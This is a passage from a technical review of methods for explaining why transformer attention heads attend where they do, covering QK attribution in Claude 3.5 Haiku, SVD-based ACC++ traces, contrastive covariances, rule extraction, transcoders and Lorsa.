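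In the head's OV circuit, the strongest pair connects a feature for "the current token is a line break" with one for "say a line break". A frozen-attention graph would capture only this part, which looks the same as in a head that copies literally. The difference is in the QK circuit, where a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacts with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head matches by sound before copying as usual.

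Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers tended to match exact tokens, while those in middle layers matched more loosely.

The evidence for the rhyme head consists of attention patterns and attributions on example texts. We could test it by replacing the "ee" feature at the line break with one for a different vowel and checking whether "gleam" stops attending there. We would also need to know how the model computes the sound of "dream" and moves it to the line break.

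Outsiders can now look for similar heads in open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages on the website Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Visitors can search for induction heads by a score that measures how strongly a head attends when text repeats literally. This score will miss many heads that match tokens more loosely. For example, "gleam" and "dream" are different tokens, so the rhyme match would not count towards the score.

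### A head that attends to what doesn't belong

The last head, in the middle layers of Haiku, mostly attends between places, people and teams. At first its attention pattern looked odd. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although he is better known for playing for the Nets. When Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

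They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that chose among the five at random would do this about 20% of the time.

To find out why, the researchers used simple sentences to compute the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city. They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, leaving only what was specific to each place. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries.

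By this measure, the head lowers the scores of the four local cities without raising the foreign city's score, and the softmax then shifts attention to the foreign city. If each local city had a score of −2 and the foreign city had a score of 0, the foreign city would get an attention weight of about 0.65 and each local city about 0.09. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. It resembles what the discordance heads do with bananas and colours.

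The head's query and key matrices reverse the sign of the similarity between the directions for a country and its own cities. In the residual stream, before the head applies these matrices, the cosine similarity is positive, averaging +0.17. Comparing the "France" and "Paris" directions at that stage would therefore lead us to expect a head that attends between places to prefer Paris. We can see the reversal only by looking at the directions through the head's QK circuit.

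The pattern was much less clean in ordinary text. Some of the texts on which the head was most active had nothing to do with places, and in others it attended between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, but they don't claim to fully explain even those examples.

### How a Zambian feature reached the word "a"

One of the confusing examples was the most informative. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". From the tokens alone, we would probably dismiss this as noise.

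In QK attribution, however, the pair that contributed most to the score matched a query feature for Ivory Coast with a key feature for Zambia. The Zambia feature was active at the word "a", which has no connection with Zambia. The head was attending from a position with the feature for Ivory Coast, which did not fit the text, to one with the feature for Zambia, which did.

The researchers tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" in the text. The attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. This is well above the values for Zambia and Lusaka, which supports same-set suppression, but it is also far below 0.87. Something about Ivory Coast, or how its name fits into the sentence, must make the attention unusually strong, and same-set suppression alone doesn't explain it.

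The top pair, Ivory Coast and Zambia, interacted positively, whereas the cosine similarities for unrelated countries and cities were close to zero. These results may be compatible, because subtracting the averages from the queries and keys removes any general tendency for places to attend to each other, so the cosines would not show it. The head may attend to places by default, except those that belong together.

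The researchers then looked for the source of the Zambian feature. The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They searched for heads that attended from "a" to that word and found one in an earlier layer whose OV circuit writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys read. This is K-composition, as in the textbook induction circuit, except that the earlier head passes along information about a country instead of the identity of the previous word.

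An SAE could have found the Zambian feature on "a" without this work. But from only the feature's direction and the word, we might well have concluded that the feature was misfiring or mislabeled. We would not have known that an earlier head had copied it from "chikumbuso", or that a later head would use it in computing where to attend.

The trace still has gaps. Luger and colleagues identified the earlier head from where it attends and what its OV circuit writes. Removing that head and checking whether "Ivory" still attends to "a" would test the connection directly. We also don't know why the earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso". Finding out would take another QK attribution, for that head.

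## What other methods explain why a head attends where it does?

QK attribution depends on a learned dictionary of features. Some researchers have instead split attention scores along directions taken from the head's own weights or from labelled examples. Others keep SAE features but turn them into general rules, so they don't have to explain the same head again for every prompt.

### Splitting the query-key matrix into directions

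Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms. For a head's query-key matrix, it gives

W_Q^T W_K = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T

The u_k are perpendicular unit vectors on the query side, the v_k are perpendicular unit vectors on the key side, and σ_k is the strength of the connection between them. The attention score becomes

score(t, s) = Σ_k (x_t · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s) / √d_head

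With SVD, each query direction interacts with only one key direction, so the number of terms is at most the head's dimension, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. A dictionary can have hundreds of millions of feature pairs. SVD can also simplify a table of pairs. For the Gemma-2-2B head that compared conditional phrases with performance metrics, it replaces the four interaction weights of about ±0.325 with one term of strength 0.65, if the two feature directions are perpendicular.

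However, a singular direction may not correspond to one concept. In the made-up table for "Aunt Mary", each feature interacted only with its partner, with a weight of 1. The original features are valid singular directions for that table, but so are their sum and difference (scaled to unit length), which mix the two concepts. This ambiguity arises because the weights are equal, which is rare in real heads. But SVD always produces perpendicular directions, and the directions that represent concepts may not be perpendicular.

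Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, tested whether a few of these terms account for most of a score. They studied GPT-2 small on a standard task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had mapped the heads involved, including "name movers" that attend from the last word to the correct name and copy it.

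For each score, Franco and Crovella discarded as noise the largest group of terms whose sum was zero or less. If the terms are 6, 4, 1, 0.5, −0.7 and −1, the four smallest add up to −0.2 and count as noise. The remaining 6 and 4 add up to 10, close to the full score of 9.8. In the real model, usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. Scores on a sample of ordinary text were also sparse.

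For heads with known roles, the number of terms fit the role. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used one term. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token used a broad set of terms, as expected if it compares the tokens in many respects.

To trace a score back, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head had written along the remaining directions, and kept the smallest set of heads that supplied at least 70% of the total. They then repeated this for each of those heads that put more than half its attention on one token. They ran the trace on 256 prompts, starting from three name movers. Of the heads on the most frequent connections, 52% belonged to the known circuit (precision), and they included 69% of that circuit's heads (recall). The other heads are not necessarily errors, because the known circuit may be incomplete.

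Interventions supported the trace. Removing what a head had written along the chosen directions usually made the model worse at the task, and doubling it usually made the model better. These edits were so small that the vectors before and after generally had a cosine similarity above 0.999. But the trace left out MLP layers, and it explained raw attention scores instead of attention weights.

### A linear substitute for the softmax

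Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, reformulate the task as a counterfactual problem. When a head attends to a token, they look for a small set of earlier components and a small subspace that the attention depends on. The head would not have attended to that token without what those components wrote to that subspace.

The softmax makes this hard to solve exactly. In a poster on the work, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, define a linear substitute called relative attention:

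relative attention(t, s) = score(t, s) − average score of the other positions

If a position receives more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. The formula for relative attention is linear, so the value can be divided exactly among singular directions and earlier components. A signal that adds the same amount to every score contributes nothing to relative attention, which avoids one of the problems with explaining raw scores.

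The average treats all rival positions alike, though, while the softmax is sensitive mainly to the strongest ones. Suppose a head can attend to ten positions. The chosen position and one rival both score 4, and the other eight score −4. Signal P adds 1 to the chosen position's score, and signal Q lowers each of the eight weak scores by 1. The table compares the credit that relative attention assigns to each signal with the effect of removing it.

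| Signal | Relative attention credit | Attention weight after removal |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | falls from 0.50 to 0.27 |
| Q | 0.89 | stays at 0.50 |

Relative attention would therefore put Q into the explanation even though Q makes almost no difference.

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to move often puts most of its weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. In their 2025 work, Franco and Crovella also attribute attention sinks to control signals, on the source token in GPT-2 and on the destination token in Gemma-2 2B. We could easily overlook such signals if we searched only for features that describe the text.

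### Removing signals until the attention disappears

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, went back to the real softmax. Their method, ACC++, explains one head's attention from a destination token to a source token in four steps:

1. Split the destination's vector into the outputs of all earlier components, meaning the token embedding, attention heads and MLP layers.
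2. Project each output onto each of the head's query-side singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidates with the highest estimates one at a time, recomputing the weight after each removal, until it falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates form the explanation. A separate search on the key side removes each candidate from all source positions at once. The researchers then repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the signals. The whole trace requires only one run of the model.

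The third step uses integrated gradients. Let c_ij be the amount that candidate i adds to the score of position j, and let p_j(α) be the attention weight on j when we multiply all the scores by α. The credit for candidate i at the chosen position s is

credit_i = ∫₀¹ p_s(α) × (c_is − Σ_j p_j(α) c_ij) dα

The expression in brackets is the candidate's contribution at s minus its average contribution across positions. This average gives more weight to positions that receive more attention, which relative attention does not do.

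The formula works for any terms that add up to the scores, including feature pairs. In the earlier example with positions A and B, the pair f1 and g1 gets no credit because it adds the same amount to both scores. The pair f2 and g2 gets 0.20, and the pair f1 and g2 gets −0.10. These credits sum to 0.10, which is the difference between A's weight of 0.60 and the 0.50 it would have if both scores were zero.

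Using the true softmax and more precise candidates made the graphs much smaller. These are the average sizes on IOI prompts:

| Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, 2025 method | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller graphs matched known circuits about as well as the larger ones did, and most signals used a single singular direction. But a small graph may miss real causes. The search stops as soon as the attention weight falls below the threshold, so if many signals supported the weight, the explanation leaves some of them out. The threshold is a rule of thumb, between 1.5 and 2.5 times an equal share of the attention, and a lower value gives a larger graph.

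Singular directions don't come with descriptions, so Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the token pairs where it was strongest. A judge model then checked the description against those pairs and random ones. The description fitted the strong examples significantly better than the random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is weak because a vague description can pass it.

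ACC++ traces also stop at MLP layers. A graph can show that an MLP layer wrote a signal, but not which earlier components caused the layer to write it.

### One head can attend for different reasons

An ACC++ graph contains more information than a list of heads like the ones for Llama's multiple-choice prompts, because each edge also records the direction the head read.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in two name orders and 15 wordings, and grouped the prompts by how many edges and directions their circuits shared. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made little difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

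One name mover head in GPT-2 small accounts for much of the split. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct next word is "Kelly", the second of the two names. Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" whose automatic description is "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover attends from there to "Kelly".

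This cue would pick the wrong name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer is "Justin". On this prompt, the same name mover receives signals whose descriptions are vaguer and refer to parallel or repeated structure. Its combined query-side signals have a negative cosine similarity between representative circuits for the two name orders.

Listing only the heads would therefore have hidden a real difference. The labels for that difference are less certain, because a language model wrote them based on examples. Prompts with three names would help test the "second item" label, because the second name would no longer also be the last.

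The team found a similar pattern across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in the multilingual model mGPT, where IOI circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The heads were largely the same across languages, but some signals were specific to one language. The difference between two languages' circuits correlated with the difference in their syntax (0.83) and with their distance in the language family tree (0.88). Four languages give only six pairs, so these correlations could easily change with more data.

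### Comparing matches with mismatches

With singular directions, researchers first find a direction and then have to work out what it means. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* starts with a chosen property, such as an item's category, and looks for the directions along which a head compares it.

They collect queries, keys that match the query on that property, and keys that do not match, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then multiply each query by each key to form a matrix, average over many examples, and subtract:

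ΔC = average of q k_match^T − average of q k_mismatch^T

An SVD of ΔC gives the relevant directions in the head's query and key spaces. The number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the comparison uses.

The subtraction removes whatever the matching and mismatching keys have in common. Suppose queries and keys have two independent coordinates, each +1 or −1. The first is the category, and the second is a property that the query shares with both kinds of key. The average matrix is diagonal, with entries 1 and 1 for matches and −1 and 1 for mismatches. The difference has entries 2 and 0, so only the category remains.

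The researchers first tested the method on an artificial task where a single attention head had to find one of 16 items by matching two hidden variables. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had room to keep them separate. Otherwise, the head stored them in superposition and the estimates failed. In a head where the method worked, swapping both variables' coordinates between the keys of two items moved all the attention from one item to the other. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

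They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that attend to list items in a requested category. They found a single direction each for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries. This may partly reflect the set-up, because if every query asks for fruit, the queries are nearly identical and ΔC is close to one-dimensional however the head represents categories.

The interventions are better evidence. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the five-dimensional category subspace moved attention, for example from a fruit to an animal, far more effectively than swapping coordinates in random subspaces. Some attention did not move, so the heads also depend on something outside this subspace.

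Another experiment used lists of objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question such as "Which box is the jam in?" A head could find the right box from the object's name or from its place in the list. The researchers separated the two by comparing prompts that differed in only one of them. List order usually took up a subspace of two or three dimensions, and the object's name took up one of nine or ten. Changing either subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

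The researchers can also split each attention score into a part from list order, a part from the object's name and a remainder that neither explains. If the subspaces for order and name overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever they remove first. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the name part favoured another, which the final attention weights could easily have hidden.

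This method works only if researchers already suspect the right property and can build examples that isolate it. It would have been hard to use on the Haiku head that attended from "Ivory" to "a", because nobody would have thought to contrast words that carry a Zambian feature with words that don't. It also stops at the head's queries and keys, so it does not identify which earlier components wrote the property there.

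### Turning features into rules

QK attribution and ACC++ explain a head's attention on one prompt at a time. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) instead looked for rules that describe a feature on any text. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and used existing SAEs for the heads' inputs.

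An input feature can switch on an output feature if the head attends to it and if the head's value matrix turns it into something that the output feature detects. The team measured these conditions with two numbers. The attention score of a query feature and a key feature is essentially their interaction weight. The value score of a key feature k for an output feature is

value score(k) = d_k^T W_V^T u

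where d_k is the decoder vector of k and u is the output feature's encoder vector. If both numbers are high, they yield a skip-gram rule, written [key] … [query] → output. For example, one feature in the first layer is active on "then" if "If" came earlier.

To limit the search, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores for each output feature, then the 100 best query features for each key feature. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by gradients on a small sample of text. A rule predicts that the output feature is active whenever the rule's query feature is active at the current position and its key feature is active at that position or any earlier one.

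They tested the rules on 100 output features from each head and reported that about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Gradient ranking identified more of the active cases with fewer rules, but its precision was lower. Features in later layers needed more rules and were predicted less accurately.

The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts where a feature was most active with texts where it was completely inactive, and did not test the rules on weak activations. A list of 100 rules is also not easy to understand, even though it is explicit.

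Skip-gram rules also ignore competition between tokens, so the team looked for absence rules, in which another token suppresses the output feature. One feature is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" also appears. Suppose "://" has an attention score of 2 and adds 1 to the output feature, "twitter" has a score of 3 and subtracts 0.2, and a third token has a score of 0 and no effect. Without "twitter", the output feature receives 0.88. Adding "twitter" moves most of the attention to that token and lowers the total to 0.12.

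Activating examples are unlikely to reveal an absence rule, because the rule shows up in texts where the feature is weak. In the first layer, the researchers confirmed the effect by adding the suppressing word to the start of texts that normally activate the feature. Adding more copies lowered the activation further. It is less clear how common such rules are, because the paper gives the share of features as over a fourth, over a third and a majority in different places. Between 5% and 25% of texts that fit a skip-gram rule also contained a suppressing feature.

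The team also found a few counting rules. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, a pattern that no rule about a single earlier token can describe.

The search assumes that a head copies the same feature that attracts its attention. This was not true of the "Aunt Sally" heads in Haiku. A search that starts from high value scores would begin with the "Aunt" feature those heads copied, and might never reach the "title preceding name" feature that explains their attention.

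### How the methods compare

| Method | Training needed | Labelled contrasts needed | Result | Treatment of softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Dictionaries for the layers studied | No | Pairs of features on one prompt | Splits the score, so researchers must compare positions themselves |
| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | None | No | Signals from earlier components on one prompt, with automatic descriptions | Uses the true attention weight |
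| Contrastive covariance | None | Yes | Subspaces for properties chosen in advance | Splits the score, but interventions measure changes in attention |
| Rule extraction (Friedman and colleagues) | SAEs for the heads' inputs and outputs | No | Rules meant to hold on any text | Skip-gram rules ignore it, and absence and counting rules partly account for it |

The studies used different models and tasks, so their results do not show which method is most accurate. ACC++ is the most practical way to survey many prompts in an open model, because it doesn't need trained dictionaries or a guess about what the head compares. Contrastive covariance gives clearer meanings when researchers have such a guess. For an unexpected mechanism like the Zambian one, SAE features still seem more useful than singular directions, because each feature comes with text examples and can be active on a word that gives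 no hint of it.

Researchers could also apply the softmax credit formula in ACC++ to the feature pairs from QK attribution, since the formula does not depend on singular directions. This would explain the attention weight itself in terms of readable features, but they would need to compute the feature pairs at every source position, including those the head ignored.

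## Are attention heads the right units for explaining attention?

QK attribution and most of its alternatives explain the attention of one head at a time. This works best if each head has only one behaviour, which training does not require. Researchers have run into three difficulties. A single head can have several unrelated behaviours. One behaviour may depend on several heads, so that none of them shows it cleanly. And a behaviour may need so many dimensions that it is hard to describe even after we have isolated it.

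### The line-width head

Luger and colleagues found a clear case of one attention head with several behaviours in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had found that this head helps the model work out how wide a line of text is. At a line break, the head attends to the previous line break and computes the width from the output of character-counting heads in the layer before.

The same head shows two more behaviours on ordinary text. Haiku's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from one part to an earlier part, for example from "ability" to "interpret".

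Tokens that look different to us can produce similar activations, so the three behaviours might still be a single behaviour inside the head. To check, the team collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at token pairs where its output was large, then ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. PCA can mislead, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that determine the attention score, and the team uses it only to suggest hypotheses. But the clusters matched the token patterns, and the three behaviours covered most of the examples the team looked at.

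Even in this easy case, the team knew what the behaviour was about but not its exact rule. When they kept a prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. QK attribution on individual examples had paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated the limit at 1986. Attributions show only which features interacted on the chosen examples, so we can find where a rule stops only by trying inputs that might break it.

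### Why a head can have several behaviours without superposition

If an MLP neuron responds to two unrelated things, superposition must be involved. Suppose a neuron is active on both Korean text and academic citations. Its output is always a multiple of one fixed vector w. An output of 2w could come from either kind of text, so later layers can distinguish them only by using other neurons as well. Each meaning then depends on several neurons, which is superposition by definition.

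An attention head doesn't have this problem, because it can write in many directions. Suppose a head's OV circuit writes (1, 0) when the head attends to the "1" in 1776, and (0, 1) when it attends to "interpret". A later feature that reads only the first coordinate responds to years, and one that reads only the second responds to split words. Neither feature requires input from another head. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so it can have many separate behaviours.

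Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head also involves superposition. They propose testing this by looking for weights that split such a head into three new heads, each with one behaviour, and checking that the new heads together reproduce the original head's output.

Splitting a head also splits its softmax, which could change the result. Suppose a token has one match for behaviour P and another for behaviour Q, both with the same high score, while all other scores are very low. The original head gives each match an attention weight of about 0.5, but two separate heads would each give their match a weight of almost 1, making the combined output about twice as large. This should matter little for the line-width head, because its behaviours start from different tokens (line breaks, later parts of words and the endings of years) and so rarely compete.

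In other heads, competition could be part of the behaviour itself. A head could follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" by giving A the higher score. Luger and colleagues point out that they would have missed such rules because they examined one pair of tokens at a time.

### The answer-selection head

The team also re-examined a head that Kamath and colleagues had studied on the multiple-choice prompt. In ordinary text, the examples where this head was most active included no multiple-choice questions. PCA didn't help either, because the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

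QK attribution was more informative. The team applied it to a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, and a query feature was active because the model was about to produce such content. The OV circuit then copied the marked content. However, the three texts activated entirely different features, so the head might have one general behaviour or many that only share this pattern.

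The team projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that the closest features after projection were other markers of relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream, but the key weights bring them close to it. The query weights do the same for features on the query side. When the team ran a similar analysis on the years behaviour of the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

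Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has just one behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples and have no description of the head precise enough to check against new text.

If they are right, this behaviour needs many dimensions, at least for copying, because the head must copy many kinds of content. Matching may need fewer dimensions. If the key weights combine many markers of relevance, a few directions might be enough to recognise them all.

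Luger and colleagues think most behaviours may need two to six dimensions, but that some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also identified subspaces that ranged from one dimension to about ten.

### What should count as one behaviour?

A penalty that Jermyn and colleagues designed gives a precise version of this question. They tried to replace an attention layer in a language model with a wider layer containing many simple heads, which they trained to produce the same output. To keep the heads simple, they wanted to charge each one

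cost = (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

Here W_QK and W_OV are the head's combined query-key and value-output matrices, and ‖W‖ is the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values. A matrix made of N perpendicular terms of strength 1 has a nuclear norm of N.

If β = 0.75, a head that follows three independent rules, each with one thing to match and one thing to write, has a penalty of (3 × 3)^0.75 ≈ 5.2. Splitting it into three heads with one rule each lowers the total penalty to 3.

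A simple induction head that can match any of three tokens and copy any of three others also has a penalty of 5.2. Replacing it with heads that each match one token and copy one token would take nine heads, one for each combination, with a total penalty of 9. Splitting this head would therefore increase the penalty, so it stays whole.

By this standard, matches and contents belong to one behaviour if they combine freely. The line-width head should be split, because the "1" of a year is unrelated to the first half of a word. The answer-selection head is harder to judge. It should stay whole if a marker of relevance can go with any content, but some of it should be split off if sentiment markers only go with sentiment labels.

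The replacement layer produced some heads that followed a single rule and some that seemed to perform induction. But the results were messy and the team could not solve the training problems, so they turned to simpler experiments, most of which reused the original model's attention patterns.

### Dictionaries of what attention layers write

The simplest of these methods is to train an SAE on the output of an attention layer. The SAE learns sparse features of the heads' combined output at a single position, so it can assign different features to different behaviours of one head, and can also represent a behaviour shared by several heads as one feature.

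Researchers showed in 2024 why studying the features of attention-output SAEs can be better than studying whole heads. They used the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where each prompt joins two names with "and" and then repeats one of them. Earlier work had found that induction heads produce a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal was. The SAE features suggested that it was whether the name had first appeared before or after "and", since some features were active in the first case and another was active in the second. These features came mostly from the same induction head, whose attention pattern looked like ordinary induction in both cases.

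To test this, the researchers changed the prompt, recorded the outputs of two layers with induction heads at the repeated name, and inserted them into the original run. When they replaced all the names and added filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model kept about 93% of the preference for the correct name that it loses when these outputs are removed. When they only changed "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. This fits a later finding by Franco and colleagues that singular directions also separated GPT-2's circuits by the order of the names.

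The SAEs were unreliable in layers 0, 7 and 8. Replacing the output of any one of these layers with its SAE reconstruction made the model noticeably worse at the task, so the researchers could not trace the whole circuit through SAE features.

Attention-output SAEs also cannot explain why a head attends where it does, because they decompose an output that already includes the effect of the attention pattern. The 2024 study explained part of a later head's attention with a form of QK attribution, multiplying SAE features through the model's own query and key weights. Eight feature pairs accounted for 62% of the variance in the interactions studied.

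Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output features to attribution graphs. The new features showed the layer and position at which attention had moved information, but they helped less than the researchers had expected. The researchers could often have guessed these features from a graph that had only cross-layer transcoder features.

### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder also learns how its features move between positions. It has an encoder that computes feature activations at each source position, and a decoder that writes the result at the destination. In between, each feature i has its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

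activation of i at t = Σ_s (Σ_h c_ih A_h(t, s)) × a_i(s)

Here a_i(s) is the feature's activation at source s, and A_h(t, s) is the original attention weight of head h from t to s. The learned coefficients c_ih can be negative. An extra "head" that always attends to the current position lets a feature stay at the same position.

For example, suppose head 1 splits its attention equally between tokens A and B, while head 2 attends only to B. A feature with c = 1 for head 1 and c = −0.5 for head 2 gets 0.5 from A and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from B, so together the two heads move information only from A. Neither attention pattern shows this on its own, since head 1 attends to both tokens and head 2 ignores A. Researchers call this attention superposition.

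Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had attention patterns that made sense. One attended to whatever was out of place, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s or the first break in a repeating pattern of code. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads.

The team then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse and more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The team took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

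Redundant heads might explain part of the difference. Suppose two heads both copy "you" from the same earlier token. One feature that can use both heads covers the whole behaviour, but if each feature is limited to a single head, we need two. That would double the number of active features even though we could understand either head on its own. Redundancy doesn't explain the odd attention between unrelated tokens as naturally.

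We can use these transcoders to find which heads move a feature and between which tokens. But they take every attention weight A_h(t, s) from the original model, so we can't use them to explain why a head gave a token that weight.

The features can also be used to estimate how many dimensions of content a behaviour moves. Each feature can write in only one direction, so a behaviour that copies many kinds of content should appear as a group of features with the same mixture of heads. If behaviours were either narrow rules or broad copying, we would expect many small groups and a few large ones. Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law, so there may be no natural boundary between the two.

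### SAEs on value vectors

To look for behaviours that extend across layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the concatenated value vectors of all the heads in a layer. One SAE covered layer 4, another layer 10, and a third both layers. They chose these two layers of the 18-layer model because they had the clearest induction heads.

To reach the same error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers.

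The saving from a shared dictionary is weaker evidence that heads in the two layers cooperate. Both layers compute their values from the same residual stream, where a feature written early usually remains available later. A feature for "Paris" could therefore appear in the values of both layers, and a shared dictionary would need to represent it only once. This saving would appear even if the heads in the two layers never contributed to the same behaviour.

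Like attention-output SAEs, these dictionaries have no part that models queries and keys, so they cannot explain attention patterns.

### Dictionaries for the attention pattern itself

Jermyn and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a method they call QK diagonalisation. One encoder turns a head's query into a list of features, and another turns its key into a list of the same length. Query feature 1 can interact only with key feature 1, query feature 2 only with key feature 2, and so on:

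score(t, s) ≈ Σ_i f_i(t) g_i(s)

The softmax of these scores should match the head's real attention pattern. If this worked, each pair would be a readable reason why the head attends, and we would no longer need to search a huge table of feature pairs.

SVD already gives an exact one-to-one split of this kind, so a learned version is useful only if it uses far fewer active features than SVD has terms, or if its features are easier to understand. Jermyn and colleagues found no set-up that used far fewer active features and had a normalised error below about 0.25.

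In almost every version tested, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect. The other features were mostly inactive or cancelled each other out, and adding more features did not reduce the error. The induction features were usually interpretable. For example, one was for surnames, one for syllables in words starting with C or K, and one for compass and spatial directions.

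The team suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs can't reproduce real attention patterns. They therefore moved on to QK features in which the query and key features each have several dimensions. They described this work as preliminary, so poor training remains a possible explanation.

The earlier query and key dictionaries for GPT-2 small were more successful, reproducing attention patterns well enough to recover almost all of the model's performance with only 14 to 20 active features in each dictionary. Unlike in the other project, any query feature could interact with any key feature. This may be why so few features were enough, but we can't be sure because the two projects used different models and measures.

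The GPT-2 dictionaries also suggest why a model might have several heads that seem to do the same thing. Several query features interacted with the same key feature for names, including one active on prepositions and conjunctions and another active on titles that usually come before a name. At least one name-copying head responded more strongly to some of these query features than to others. GPT-2's "redundant" name movers may therefore specialize in different contexts where a name is needed.

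One of the most frequently active query features made several heads use the beginning of the text as an attention sink, so it may act as a general off switch.

### Lorsa

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* takes a more ambitious approach, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa. It replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of new heads that have their own attention patterns. Each Lorsa head reads one direction w_v at the source and writes one direction w_o at the destination:

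z(t) = Σ_s A(t, s) × (w_v · x_s)

output(t) = z(t) w_o

The layer keeps only the heads with the largest z at each token. These were the sizes for the two models in the study:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |

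The last row shows a compromise, because giving each Lorsa head its own small QK circuit worked much worse with a fixed number of parameters. Each QK circuit needed at least as many dimensions as one in the original model, so 64 Lorsa heads share each circuit in Pythia, and 128 do in Llama. Heads that share a circuit often have related functions, but not always. The poor results with small circuits, like the trouble with QK diagonalisation, suggest that matching a query to a key usually takes several dimensions.

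Many Lorsa heads have narrower functions than the original heads. In Pythia, one performs induction only for "you", and another only for last names. In Llama, six heads move the numbers in "36+62=" to the last position. For the first number, one responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* also reports induction heads that work on characters instead of whole tokens.

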